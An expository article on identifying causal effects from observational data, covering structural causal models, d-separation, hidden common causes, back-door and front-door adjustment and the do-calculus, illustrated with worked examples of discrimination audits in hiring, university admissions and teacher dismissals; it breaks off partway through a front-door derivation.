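# Recovering causal effects from observational data, with and without hidden common causes, and what this means for discrimination audits

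## Causal models, interventions and identifiability

Causal inference is the study of what would happen under an intervention. An experiment can measure this directly, but often nobody can run one, and only records of past events, called observational data, are available. Discrimination audits usually have to rely on such data. Suppose an auditor has several years of a firm's hiring records, with each applicant's sex, some qualifications and the firm's decision, and wants to know whether sex changed the decisions. This means comparing two hiring rates that nobody observed: the rate if every applicant had been a man, and the rate if every applicant had been a woman. Such a rate is *identifiable* if the records, together with assumptions about what influences what, determine its value. If they do not, more records of the same sort will not help. Whether a rate is identifiable depends mostly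 on hidden common causes, which are unrecorded factors that influence two or more of the recorded variables.

### Why a difference in rates does not settle the question

The auditor can easily compute the gap between the firm's hiring rates for men and for women. Unfortunately the gap can be zero when the attribute matters a great deal. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, constructed an example about the dismissal of teachers. The attribute under suspicion, A, is whether a teacher started the year with a high-scoring or a low-scoring class. Half the schools stand in rich neighbourhoods and half in poor ones. In rich neighbourhoods 80% of classes are high-scoring, in poor ones 20%. The chance of dismissal depends on both facts:

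| | Low-scoring class | High-scoring class |
|---|---|---|
| Poor neighbourhood | 1% | 2% |
| Rich neighbourhood | 25% | 6.75% |

Teachers with low-scoring classes mostly work in poor neighbourhoods, where dismissals are rare, so their overall dismissal rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8%. The rate for teachers with high-scoring classes is also 5.8% (0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6.75%), so an auditor who compared the two rates would find no difference. But if we gave every teacher a low-scoring class and left the schools where they are, half the teachers would face the 1% risk and half the 25% risk, and the dismissal rate would be 13%. If we gave every teacher a high-scoring class, it would be about 4.4%.

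The observed difference can also have the opposite sign from the causal effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everybody were given the drug, and 40% would survive if nobody were. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with a symptom that only naturally resistant people develop, and this resistance accounts for the high survival rate among those who take it.

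### Structural causal models and the do-operator

To choose the right average, the auditor needs a description of how the decisions came about, usually a structural causal model. In the definition Bareinboim and colleagues use, this model has four parts: the recorded variables; background factors, whose values come from outside the model; a function for each recorded variable that computes its value from some of the other recorded variables and some of the background factors; and a probability distribution over the background factors.

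Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, wrote down a small model of this sort for admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, a well-known case in which men had a higher admission rate than women. Let A be sex (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), M the department an applicant chooses (1 for science, 0 for arts and humanities) and Y the decision (1 for admission). The background factors ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The equations are:

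- A = 1 if ε₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- M = 1 if ε₂ < 0.5 + 0.2A, otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if ε₃ < 0.1 + 0.7M, otherwise 0

Here ε₂ stands for an applicant's natural inclination towards science and ε₃ for the impression left at interview. Each draw of the three factors determines one applicant's whole record, and the probability of a record is the sum of the probabilities of the draws that produce it. Men choose science with probability 0.7 and women with probability 0.5. The admission rate is therefore 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 59% for men and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 45% for women. This 14-point gap matches the Berkeley data, although A does not appear in the equation for Y. A model in which department choice had no influence and being a man added 0.14 directly to the chance of admission would have the same gap.

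Every such model has a graph, with a point for each recorded variable and an arrow from one variable to another whenever the second variable's function takes the first as an input. The parents of Y are the variables with arrows into Y. Its ancestors are all the variables from which one can reach Y by following arrows forwards, and its descendants are all the variables one can reach from Y in the same way. By convention, Y counts as its own ancestor and descendant. The models discussed here are all acyclic, meaning that following arrows forwards never leads from a variable back to itself.

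An intervention replaces one equation in the model. To make every applicant a man, we delete the first line of the Berkeley model, write A = 1 in its place, and leave the other two lines and the distribution of the background factors unchanged. We write this intervention as do(a1), where a1 means A = 1 and a0 means A = 0, and P(y | do(a1)) is the probability of the decision y in the altered model. In the graph, the intervention removes the arrows into A and keeps the arrows out of it. For Berkeley, the altered model gives 59% under do(a1) and 45% under do(a0), the same figures as before, because nothing in the model influences both sex and the variables that sex affects. So sex did change decisions there, but only through the choice of department, and whether an auditor should count that as discrimination depends on the fairness measure. In the teacher example, the intervention does change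 the figures, because it removes the arrow from neighbourhood to class. Every class type then has the same half-and-half mix of neighbourhoods, which is why the calculation of 13% and 4.4% used equal weights.

All of this assumes that the remaining mechanisms would keep working as before, which economists call autonomy. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out that this can fail, for instance when a treatment also changes how researchers measure the outcome. They list separately the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Hiring can violate this second assumption. A firm with ten vacancies will probably hire ten people whether the applicants are all men or all women, and each applicant's chances depend on who else applied. The hiring rate under do(a1) therefore makes most sense for a firm that judges each application by a fixed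 standard, and is an approximation when applicants compete for a few posts.

### Observational, interventional and counterfactual questions

Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, arrange questions about a causal system in three levels, each of which requires more detailed information than the level below. For the hiring records they look like this:

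- Observational: what share of the women who applied did the firm hire? This is P(y | a0), and the auditor can count it.
- Interventional: what share of applicants would the firm hire if all of them were women? This is P(y | do(a0)).
- Counterfactual: the firm rejected this particular woman; would it have hired her had she been a man? Writing Y(a1) for the decision she would then have received, this is the probability that Y(a1) = 1, given that A = 0 and Y = 0.

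We can answer all three questions with the full Berkeley model. The observational and interventional answers are both 45%. For the counterfactual question, we keep each rejected woman's ε₂ and ε₃, change A to 1, and solve the equations again. The change affects only women with ε₂ between 0.5 and 0.7, who would have chosen science as men. Those who also have ε₃ between 0.1 and 0.8 go from rejected to admitted. They are 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of all women. Since 55% of women are rejected, about a quarter of the rejected women would have been admitted as men.

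The counterfactual question also goes beyond the interventional one, though less obviously. Suppose a firm decides every application by tossing a fair coin. It might hire anyone whose coin lands heads, or it might hire men on heads and women on tails. Under either rule, the firm hires half the men and half the women, and it would still hire half if all the applicants were men or all were women, so even an experiment could not reveal which rule it follows. Yet whether a rejected woman would have been hired as a man depends on the rule. If heads means a job for anyone, her coin landed tails, and a man would also have been rejected. If women are hired on tails, her coin landed heads, and as a man she would certainly have been hired. Bareinboim and colleagues use the same construction for a patient who died after treatment.

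Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that, without further assumptions, data from one level almost never determine the answers to questions at the next. If a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that it is an exception is zero. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also shows that there are no exceptions at all for the step from observation to intervention.

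### d-separation: chains, forks and colliders

The further assumptions usually take the form of a graph. The graph implies that certain variables in the records are independent, and d-separation is the rule for finding these independences. A path between two variables is any sequence of edges that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. The arrows can meet in three ways at a variable along the path.

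In a chain, such as sex → department → admission, both arrows point in the same direction. The two end variables are associated, but conditioning on the middle variable removes the association. In the Berkeley model, men and women have different admission rates overall, but both have a rate of 80% within science and 10% within arts and humanities.

A fork has a common cause in the middle. Suppose the firm recruits through several agencies, some of which supply mostly men, and trusts some agencies more than others. The agency then affects both the sex of the applicant the firm sees and the firm's decision, which gives the fork sex ← agency → decision. This fork creates an association between sex and the decision that does not come from either influencing the other. Conditioning on the agency removes that association.

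A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and conditioning on it can create an association between its causes even if they were independent. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm and half of each group is skilled, so sex and skill are independent among applicants. The firm hires all the men but only the skilled women, so both sex and skill influence the decision (sex → decision ← skill). Among its employees, every woman is skilled but only half the men are. An auditor who looks only at employees has conditioned on the collider and created an association that did not exist among applicants. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider, such as membership of the firm's pension scheme, has the same kind of effect.

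*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gives the general definition, which combines these cases. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. They are then independent given Z in every distribution that a model with this graph and independent background factors can generate.

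Independence does not imply d-separation. In the teacher example, an arrow leads from class to dismissal and a fork also joins them through the neighbourhood, so nothing d-separates the two. The dismissal rates are still equal because the influences of the class and the neighbourhood happen to cancel. Wang and colleagues report that exact cancellations have probability zero, but that a distribution without an exact cancellation can be arbitrarily close to a distribution that has one. An auditor with a limited number of records cannot tell a near cancellation from an exact one, so equal rates are weak evidence that an attribute had no effect.

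The auditor also cannot infer the graph from the records, because a chain implies the same independence in either direction. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a model with A → M → Y to one with both arrows reversed, choosing the probabilities so that the two produce identical data. If each variable copies the one before it with a 10% chance of error, then P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) is 82% in the forward chain and 50% in the reversed one, where A does not influence M or Y. In hiring, the order of events rules out the reversed chain, because a decision cannot change the applicant's sex, but hidden common causes remain possible.

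### Hidden common causes and bidirected edges

An acyclic structural causal model is *Markovian* if the background factors in different equations are independent, which means that no background factor enters two equations. In such a model, each recorded variable is independent of its other non-descendants given its parents, so the probability of a complete record is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. Deleting the term for A from this product gives the distribution under do(a). This result is called the truncated factorisation, and it makes every interventional distribution identifiable.

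An acyclic model is *semi-Markovian* if some of its recorded variables share a background factor or have correlated ones. Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, arrive at the same class from another direction. They begin with a Markovian model over all the relevant variables and then suppose that some of these, none of them a descendant of a recorded variable, are unobserved. If the firm's files leave out the agency, it turns from a recorded common cause C into a hidden one, U, and the probability of a record is now a sum:

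P(a, y) = Σ_u P(u) P(a | u) P(y | a, u)

The auditor can estimate the left-hand side. The three factors on the right all involve U, and many different choices of these factors give the same left-hand side.

Usage varies somewhat. Bareinboim and colleagues treat Markovian models as a special case of semi-Markovian models. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (Shpitser, Richardson and Robins, 2020) notes that some writers define "structural causal model" to require independent background factors, and draw every hidden common cause as a variable in the graph. The difference is a matter of convention, but a theorem about "all structural causal models" may mean different things in different papers.

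Causal graphs usually omit hidden variables and represent their influence with edges between the remaining variables. If U is hidden in a graph with arrows U → A, U → Y and A → Y, a bidirected edge, A ↔ Y, replaces U and its two arrows. The arrow A → Y stays and represents the attribute's influence on the decision, while A ↔ Y represents their hidden common causes. Omitting a hidden variable that lies between A and Y, as in A → H → Y, leaves only an ordinary arrow A → Y and does not bias an estimate of the total effect. d-separation works as before, with the bidirected edge counting as an arrow into both its ends and acting as a fork whose middle variable the auditor can never condition on.

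Two variables can also be connected by a bidirected edge alone. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of rolling two dice and recording only their sum and their difference. If the observed sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is 0. But if someone writes down 2 as the sum regardless of what the dice show, the difference is still 0 with probability one sixth. The sum and the difference are associated but neither affects the other, so the graph has a bidirected edge between them and no arrow.

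The assumptions in a causal graph are the edges it leaves out. An arrow from sex to the decision only allows for an influence, as Plečko and Bareinboim stress, and their Berkeley graph contains that arrow even though the influence is zero. Omitting the arrow rules the influence out, and omitting a bidirected edge rules out any hidden common cause of the two variables, which is often a much stronger assumption. With three variables in the order A, M, Y, there are three possible arrows and three possible bidirected edges. An auditor who draws all six assumes only the order, and cannot recover the effect of A on Y from the records. Every edge the auditor leaves out is a claim about the firm that somebody who knows the firm can dispute. Pearl is explicit that his method does not check such claims. It takes them as given and determines whether they are sufficient for computing the effect.

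### What identifiable means

Tian and Pearl define identifiability by comparing models. Let v stand for the values of all the recorded variables. The distribution P(y | do(a)) is identifiable from a graph G if, for any two models that both have the graph G,

P₁(v) = P₂(v) > 0 for every v implies P₁(y | do(a)) = P₂(y | do(a)).

This means that the graph and the distribution of the records together determine the answer, whatever the functions and the hidden variables are. The condition that the probabilities exceed zero is called positivity. If no woman has ever applied to one of the departments, the records contain no admission rate for women there, and a formula that needs this rate is undefined.

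To prove from the definition that an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models with the same graph and the same distribution of records but different values of P(y | do(a)). Bareinboim and colleagues do this for the graph with A → Y and A ↔ Y, and their equations can be illustrated with a hiring example. Two agencies supply equal numbers of applicants to a firm. One has only ever sent men, the other only women, and the files do not mention agencies. The firm hires 25% of the men and 80% of the women. If all applicants were men, half of them would come from the agency that has so far sent only women, and nobody has seen how the firm treats such men. In one model it treats them like any other men, and the hiring rate under do(a1) is 25%. In the other it hires all of them, and the rate is ½ × 25% + ½ × 100% = 62.5%. The models differ only in how the firm treats men from that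 agency, and no such men have applied, so both models generate the same files.

No method can therefore determine the rate under do(a1) from these files and this graph alone. A method that returns a single number must rely on a further assumption, which can be legitimate. Wang and colleagues mention designs in which the average effect is not identifiable from the graph alone but becomes identifiable if one also assumes that the effect is similar across certain groups. An auditor who relies on such an assumption has to defend it along with the graph.

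Non-identifiability is a different problem from having too few records. Pearl introduces it with farmers who choose which plots to fumigate based on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured. The resulting bias remains however large the sample is. In the story of the two agencies, 1,000 men in the files would give the auditor the men's hiring rate of 25% with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and 100,000 men would reduce the error to 0.14. Neither file would help the auditor choose between 25% and 62.5%. An identifiable effect can also be hard to estimate, because the relevant records are scarce. The figure of 13% in the teacher example rests largely on teachers in rich neighbourhoods with low-scoring classes, who are a tenth of the total. A file of 200 teachers would include about 20 of them and perhaps five dismissals, so the auditor would need a larger file.

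## Recovering effects when every common cause is recorded

The truncated factorisation makes every interventional distribution in a Markovian model identifiable. It follows in a few steps from the definitions of a Markovian model and an intervention.

### The truncated factorisation

In the teacher example, let C be the neighbourhood of the school, A the type of class and Y the dismissal decision. The rules of probability allow us to write the distribution of any three variables as

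P(c, a, y) = P(c) P(a | c) P(y | a, c).

With more variables, the graph makes the terms shorter. List the variables so that causes come before their effects, and give each one a term conditional on everything earlier in the list. In a Markovian model, a variable's value depends only on its parents and its own background factor, and this factor is independent of everything earlier. Once we know the parents, the other earlier variables tell us nothing more, so we can drop them:

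P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × P(v₂ | pa₂) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. For the chain sex → department → admission, the product is P(a) P(m | a) P(y | m), and the last term does not include sex.

Now apply do(a). The altered model is also Markovian, so its distribution is a product of the same kind. Its term for A is 1 for records in which A = a and 0 for all others. The remaining terms are the same as before, because the intervention did not touch their equations or background factors. For records with A = a, the distribution under the intervention is therefore the original product without the term for A. For the teachers,

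P(c, y | do(a)) = P(c) P(y | a, c).

The deletion assumes that the other mechanisms stay the same when we change the one that sets A, which Tian and Pearl call modularity. We cannot get this assumption from the records. We could also factor the teachers' distribution as P(y) P(a | y) P(c | a, y). Deleting the term for A would then leave P(y) unchanged, and the dismissal rate would be 5.8% whatever classes the teachers had. This product fits the records perfectly, but as a causal model it would mean that schools decide whom to dismiss before they assign classes. We reject it because we know that schools assign classes first.

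Several researchers arrived at this formula. Robins (1986), in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies with a sustained exposure period*, developed it for studies of deaths among workers, and it became known as the g-formula. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines called it the manipulation theorem in 1993. Wang and colleagues, who include Robins, write that Robins introduced the formula and the others rediscovered it independently, while Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, describes it as implicit in Robins's work.

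The g-formula can also handle several interventions in a row, as in Robins's problem. Workers who become disabled tend to leave their jobs. Those who leave have no further exposure to the hazard at work, but they are more likely to die. If earlier exposure also makes people leave, then leaving is both an effect of exposure and a common cause of later exposure and death, so it is hard to say whether to control for it. The g-formula avoids this dilemma. To find the death rate under a fixed schedule of exposure, we delete the terms for exposure at every date and keep the term for leaving work, which depends on the exposure the schedule has assigned up to that date.

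Some counterfactual quantities are not identifiable even in a Markovian model, which has no hidden common causes. The firm that tosses a coin for each applicant is an example.

### Adjusting for the parents of A

Deleting a term from a product is the same as dividing by it. For records with A = a,

P(v | do(a)) = P(v) / P(a | pa_A),

where pa_A stands for the values of the parents of A. Conditioning on A = a would divide by P(a) instead, which is the same number for every record. Under the intervention, a record counts for more if its value of A was rare among cases with the same parents.

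We can also write P(v) as P(pa_A) P(a | pa_A) P(v | a, pa_A). The middle term cancels, and summing over all the variables except Y gives

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, pa_A) P(pa_A),

where the sum runs over all combinations of the parents' values. In words, we take the cases with A = a, compute the decision rate separately for each combination of parents, and average these rates using each combination's share of the whole population. Wang and colleagues trace this calculation, under the name of direct standardisation, back to 1844.

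The auditor can therefore ignore many variables that affect the decision. Pearl shows this with a five-variable graph that we can turn into a hiring example. The region of a vacancy (C₁) and its seniority (C₂) both influence which agency the firm uses (C₃). Region and agency influence the sex of the applicant the firm sees. Seniority, agency and sex influence the decision. The truncated factorisation gives

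P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(c₁) P(c₂) P(c₃ | c₁, c₂) P(y | a, c₂, c₃),

with a sum over all three variables. Carrying out the sum over c₂ leaves

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(c₁) P(c₃ | c₁) P(y | a, c₁, c₃),

which is adjustment for region and agency, the two parents of A. The auditor does not need to know the seniority of the vacancies, although it affects both the choice of agency and the decision. Other sets of variables may work too, and the back-door criterion finds them.

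If A has no parents in the graph, as in the Berkeley model, there is nothing to average over, and P(y | do(a)) equals P(y | a). Department choice is an effect of sex in that model, so we do not adjust for it when we adjust for the parents of A.

The adjustment formula is correct only if the adjustment variable is where the auditor believes it is in the graph. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (Freni, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) gives an example in which the variable is a common effect of the treatment and the outcome. Raising the treatment from 0 to 1 raises the average outcome by 1, but the formula gives a fall of 1/3.

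Tian and Pearl prove that parent adjustment does not require a fully Markovian model. It is enough that no bidirected edge touches A, in other words that A shares no hidden common cause with any recorded variable. To see why, write the probability of a record as a sum over the hidden variables, as in the case of the unrecorded agency. The term for A contains none of them, so it can move outside the sum:

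P(v) = P(a | pa_A) × Σ_u P(u) × (the terms for all the other variables).

The sum on the right is P(v | do(a)). Dividing by P(a | pa_A) gives the same result as before, and we don't need to know the individual terms in the sum. Suppose diligent applicants to Berkeley tend to choose science and also do better at interview, and nobody recorded diligence. Department and admission then have a hidden common cause, but if diligence is unrelated to sex, the total effect of sex on admission is still the observed 14 points. Hidden causes of A that influence nothing else are also harmless, because they are part of A's background factor.

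### The teacher example in full

Makhlouf and colleagues assume that only the neighbourhood influences which class a teacher gets, and that only neighbourhood and class influence dismissal. The neighbourhood is then the one parent of A. Their probabilities give whole numbers of dismissals for a population of 2,000 teachers, half of them in each type of neighbourhood:

| Neighbourhood and class | Teachers | Dismissed | Weight, 1 / P(a \| c) | Dismissed × weight |
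|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, low-scoring | 800 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Poor, high-scoring | 200 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Rich, low-scoring | 200 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Rich, high-scoring | 800 | 54 | 1.25 | 67.5 |

Schools dismissed 58 of the 1,000 teachers with low-scoring classes and 58 of the 1,000 with high-scoring classes, so both observed rates are 5.8%. The weights make each group represent all 2,000 teachers. To estimate dismissals if everyone had a low-scoring class, the 200 teachers in rich neighbourhoods who had one represent all 1,000 teachers there, so each counts five times. The expected number of dismissals is then 250 in rich neighbourhoods and 10 elsewhere, or 260 out of 2,000 (13%). If everyone had a high-scoring class, it would be 67.5 in rich neighbourhoods and 20 elsewhere, or 87.5 out of 2,000 (4.375%). Both rates match the earlier equal-weight averages. The total effect of a low-scoring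 class is an increase of about 8.6 percentage points in the dismissal rate.

The figures in Makhlouf and colleagues are correct, but their general formula for the observed rate is wrong. It weights the rate in each neighbourhood by P(a | c), the share of that neighbourhood's teachers who have the class in question, when it should use P(c | a), the share of teachers with that class who work in the neighbourhood. The two are equal here because half the schools are in each type of neighbourhood and half the classes are of each type. If three quarters of the schools were in poor neighbourhoods, the observed dismissal rate for teachers with low-scoring classes would be 2.8%, but the printed formula would still give 5.8%.

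The effect also differs between neighbourhoods, which the average does not show. A low-scoring class raises the risk of dismissal from 6.75% to 25% in rich neighbourhoods but lowers it from 2% to 1% in poor ones. The total effect therefore depends on where the schools are as well as on how they treat their teachers. With the same four dismissal rates, it would change sign if more than about 95% of schools were in poor neighbourhoods. An auditor who has the separate rates should report them along with the average.

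### Positivity

The weights in the table grow as a combination becomes rarer. If only one teacher in a hundred in rich neighbourhoods had a low-scoring class, each such teacher would count as a hundred. If no teacher there had a low-scoring class, positivity would fail, because adjustment requires P(a | pa_A) to be greater than zero for every combination of parents that occurs in the population.

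*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes two reasons why a combination can be missing from the records. It may be impossible in the population, so the effect is not identifiable. Or it may be possible but absent from the sample, so the effect is identifiable but the auditor cannot yet estimate it without further assumptions. The paper's example is a sample of 246 people, including a stratum of 15 who all took the action under study. In one version, people in this stratum cannot do otherwise. In the other, one in a hundred does otherwise, but the sample includes none of them, which would happen 86% of the time with only 15 people. The data are the same in both versions, so the auditor needs outside knowledge to tell which one applies.

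If the combination is impossible, the auditor can leave out the stratum and report the effect for everybody else, or ask about an intervention that changes the action only for people who could have acted differently. A third option is to report the range of results across all possible values of the missing rate. In the example of Zivich and colleagues, if nobody took the action, the share of people with the outcome would range from 38.7%, if nobody in the empty stratum had it, to 44.8%, if everybody there did. Sometimes the researcher can use mediators to recover the missing rate under further assumptions, as *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery and anesthesia* (2025) explains, but getting the average effect requires finding every stratum with a missing combination, which is difficult when there are many strata.

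If the gap is due to chance, more records will help, and so may a statistical model that estimates the missing rate from similar strata. The result then depends on the model, even if it is a flexible machine-learning method. Zivich and colleagues tried a random forest, which sorts people into small groups called leaves. Its estimates were close to those of a simple logistic regression when each leaf had at least ten people, but with a minimum of five it could still estimate a rate of zero, which the formula would then divide by.

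Audits quickly run out of comparable people. *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* (Strittmatter and Wunsch, 2021) used Swiss records of 1.7 million employees to compare women with men who had the same recorded characteristics, such as age, education, occupation and management position. The finest comparison divided about 1.1 million private-sector employees into 844,100 groups. For 89% of women in the private sector and 70% in the public sector, no man matched on every characteristic. Restricting the comparison to women with comparable men reduced the estimated unexplained pay gap by 6% to 50%. Occupation and management position are mostly effects of sex, so an auditor who wants the total effect of sex on pay would not adjust for them. But comparing men and women in the same job requires adjusting for both, and each added characteristic leaves more women without a comparable man.

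Leaving these women out also changes whom the result applies to. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) considers a prosecutor's decisions to charge people whom the police have arrested. If the police arrested only Black people for some offence, the records contain no white suspects to compare them with. The auditor can drop that offence, but the result then applies only to the remaining offences, and the effect across all arrests may be quite different.

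### What the Markovian assumption demands of an auditor

An auditor can look for missing combinations in the records, but the Markovian assumption concerns factors that were not recorded. Ten recorded variables form 45 pairs, and the auditor must rule out a hidden common cause for each pair. Someone who wants only the effect of A can use Tian and Pearl's weaker condition and consider just the nine pairs that include A.

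The auditor is in the best position when the file contains everything the decision-maker saw. Gaebler and colleagues describe a prosecutor who sees only a suspect's race, criminal record and police report. With all three, an auditor can recover the effect of perceived race on charging among the people arrested, even if the arrests themselves were discriminatory. Without the police report, the estimate will generally be biased. It would also be biased if prosecutors read witness statements that the auditor lacks and those statements were more common in white suspects' cases.

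Records can sometimes show that a graph is wrong. Pearl notes that no missing edge is testable by itself, but that several together may imply an independence. If sex affects admission only through the department, and there are no hidden common causes, then men and women must have equal admission rates within each department. Unequal rates would show that at least one of these assumptions is false, though not which one. The teacher graph cannot be tested this way because it has an arrow between every two variables, which makes it compatible with any records.

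Suppose head teachers assign classes according to their opinion of each teacher. In rich neighbourhoods, they give the low-scoring classes to the fifth of teachers they think least of. They later dismiss 25% of these teachers and 6.75% of the others, and would have done so whatever classes they had taught. In poor neighbourhoods, they give the high-scoring classes to a fifth of teachers and the low-scoring classes to the rest. They dismiss 2% of the first group and 1% of the second, again regardless of class. The numbers of teachers and dismissals in the table stay the same, but the class now has no influence on dismissal. If all the teachers had low-scoring classes, the dismissal rate would be 5.8%, not 13%. To choose between these figures, the auditor has to find out how schools assign their classes.

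## Back-door adjustment, front-door adjustment and the do-calculus

Adjusting for the parents of A requires records of all of them. If the files omit one, or if some combination of their values never occurs, the auditor may be able to adjust for other variables instead. Pearl gives a criterion for choosing them.

### The back-door criterion

A back-door path is a path between A and Y that begins with an arrow into A. It can make A and Y associated, but A does not influence Y along it. A set of recorded variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if

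- no variable in Z is a descendant of A, and
- Z blocks every back-door path between A and Y.

The effect is then identifiable, and

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z).

This is the calculation we used for the teachers, with Z in place of the parents of A. In a Markovian model the parents always satisfy the criterion. Every back-door path goes through a parent first, and that parent cannot be a collider on the path because it has an arrow into A.

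Take again the firm whose vacancies differ in region and seniority. Its graph has four back-door paths:

- sex ← agency → decision
- sex ← region → agency → decision
- sex ← agency ← seniority → decision
- sex ← region → agency ← seniority → decision

Adjusting for the agency alone blocks all of these paths except the last, which it opens because the agency is a collider there. Also adjusting for either region or seniority blocks that path again. An auditor whose files omit the region can therefore use agency and seniority, even though seniority is not a parent of sex. Pearl makes the same point with a slightly larger graph, and adds that a researcher can use the criterion to look for the set that is cheapest to measure or gives the least sampling error.

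### Adjustments that do harm

Adjusting for everything in the file can create a gap where there was none. Suppose the agency influences neither the applicant's sex nor the decision. Half the firm's vacancies are in the capital and, independently, half are senior. Every vacancy attracts the same number of applicants. Men make up 80% of applicants in the capital and 20% elsewhere. The firm hires 20% of applicants for senior posts and 60% for junior ones, regardless of sex. It uses a large agency for any vacancy that is senior or in the capital, and a small agency for the rest.

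The only back-door path is now sex ← region → agency ← seniority → decision, and the collider already blocks it. The firm hires 40% of men and 40% of women, which correctly shows no effect. An auditor who adjusts for the agency gets a different answer:

| | Share of applicants | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small agency | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| Large agency | 75% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Adjusted rate | | 43.3% | 35% |

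The large agency's vacancies outside the capital are all senior, and most of the women it supplies apply for those. Comparing men and women within the agency therefore means comparing applicants for different kinds of posts.

Adjusting for a descendant of A can also hide a real effect. In the Berkeley model, 60% of applicants choose science, so adjusting for department gives both sexes an admission rate of 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52% and hides the 14-point total effect.

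The back-door criterion is slightly stricter than necessary. Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, give Shpitser's exact version, which excludes only those descendants of A that lie on a causal path from A to Y or descend from a variable after A on such a path, Y included. For example, sex affects shoe size, but adjusting for shoe size does no harm if it has no connection with the decision.

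### The three rules of do-calculus

If A and Y share a hidden common cause, no adjustment can block the path A ↔ Y, but the effect is sometimes still identifiable. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do. If we can use them to reach an expression without do, the auditor can compute it.

The rules apply to any disjoint sets of variables X, Y, Z and W, where X and W may be empty. Each rule requires a d-separation to hold in a graph with some arrows deleted. Deleting the arrows into a variable also deletes its bidirected edges, but deleting the arrows out of it does not.

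Rule 1 lets us add or drop an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X. This is ordinary d-separation, applied to the model after the intervention on X.

Rule 2 lets us exchange an intervention for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z. With the arrows out of Z gone, only back-door paths from Z to Y remain. If X and W block them all, seeing that Z has the value z tells us as much about Y as setting it to z.

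Rule 3 lets us add or drop an intervention:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into Z(W). Here Z(W) means those members of Z that are not ancestors of any variable in W in the graph without the arrows into X. The rule covers interventions on Z that make no difference to Y.

Rule 3 would be false without the restriction to Z(W). Suppose a hidden agency influences both sex and the decision, sex has no influence on the decision, and W is the applicant's first name. In the records, the name is a clue to the sex, and so to the agency and the decision. If we made every applicant a woman, the name would no longer be a clue to the agency. P(y | do(a), w) therefore differs from P(y | w). Because sex is an ancestor of the name, rule 3 keeps the arrows into sex, and the bidirected edge between sex and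 the decision prevents us from applying the rule.

The back-door formula takes three lines:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | do(a), z) P(z | do(a))
= Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z | do(a))
= Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z)

The first line follows from ordinary probability. The next uses rule 2, which applies because Z blocks every back-door path. The last uses rule 3, which applies because intervening on A cannot change variables that are not descendants of A.

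Other researchers later proved the rules of the do-calculus complete, meaning they are enough to derive every identifiable effect. However, Tian and Shpitser (2009) point out in *On Identifying Causal Effects* that there is no general guidance on which rule to try next.

### Deriving the front-door formula

Pearl's example of an effect that we can recover without back-door adjustment is the effect of smoking on lung cancer. Suppose an unknown gene makes people crave nicotine and also causes cancer, so that smoking and cancer share a hidden common cause. Suppose also that smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and that the gene affects tar only by making people smoke. The graph is A → M → Y with A ↔ Y, where A is smoking, M is tar and Y is cancer. We can find the effect of smoking on tar because nothing confounds it. We can find the effect of tar on cancer by adjusting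 for smoking, which blocks the path M ← A ↔ Y. Combining the two gives the effect of smoking on cancer.

In general, a set of mediators M satisfies the front-door criterion if

- M intercepts every directed path from A to Y,
- there is no unblocked back-door path from A to M, and
- A blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

The table derives the formula for the smoking graph. Each line is equal to P(y | do(a)).

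| | Expression | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Σ_m P(y \| do(a), m) P(m \| do(a)) | Probability |
| 2 | Σ_m P(y \| do(a), m) P(m \| a) | Rule 2. Without the arrows out of A, the only path between A and M is A ↔ Y ← M, and the collider Y blocks it. |
| 3 | Σ_m P(y \| do(a), do(m)) P(m \| a) | Rule 2. Without the arrows into A and out of M, no path connects M and Y. |
| 4 | Σ_m P(y \| do(m)) P(m \| a) | Rule 3. Without the arrows into A and into M, no path connects A and Y. |
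| 5 | Σ_m P(m \| a) Σ_a′ P(y \| do(m), a′) P(a′ \| do(m)) | Probability |
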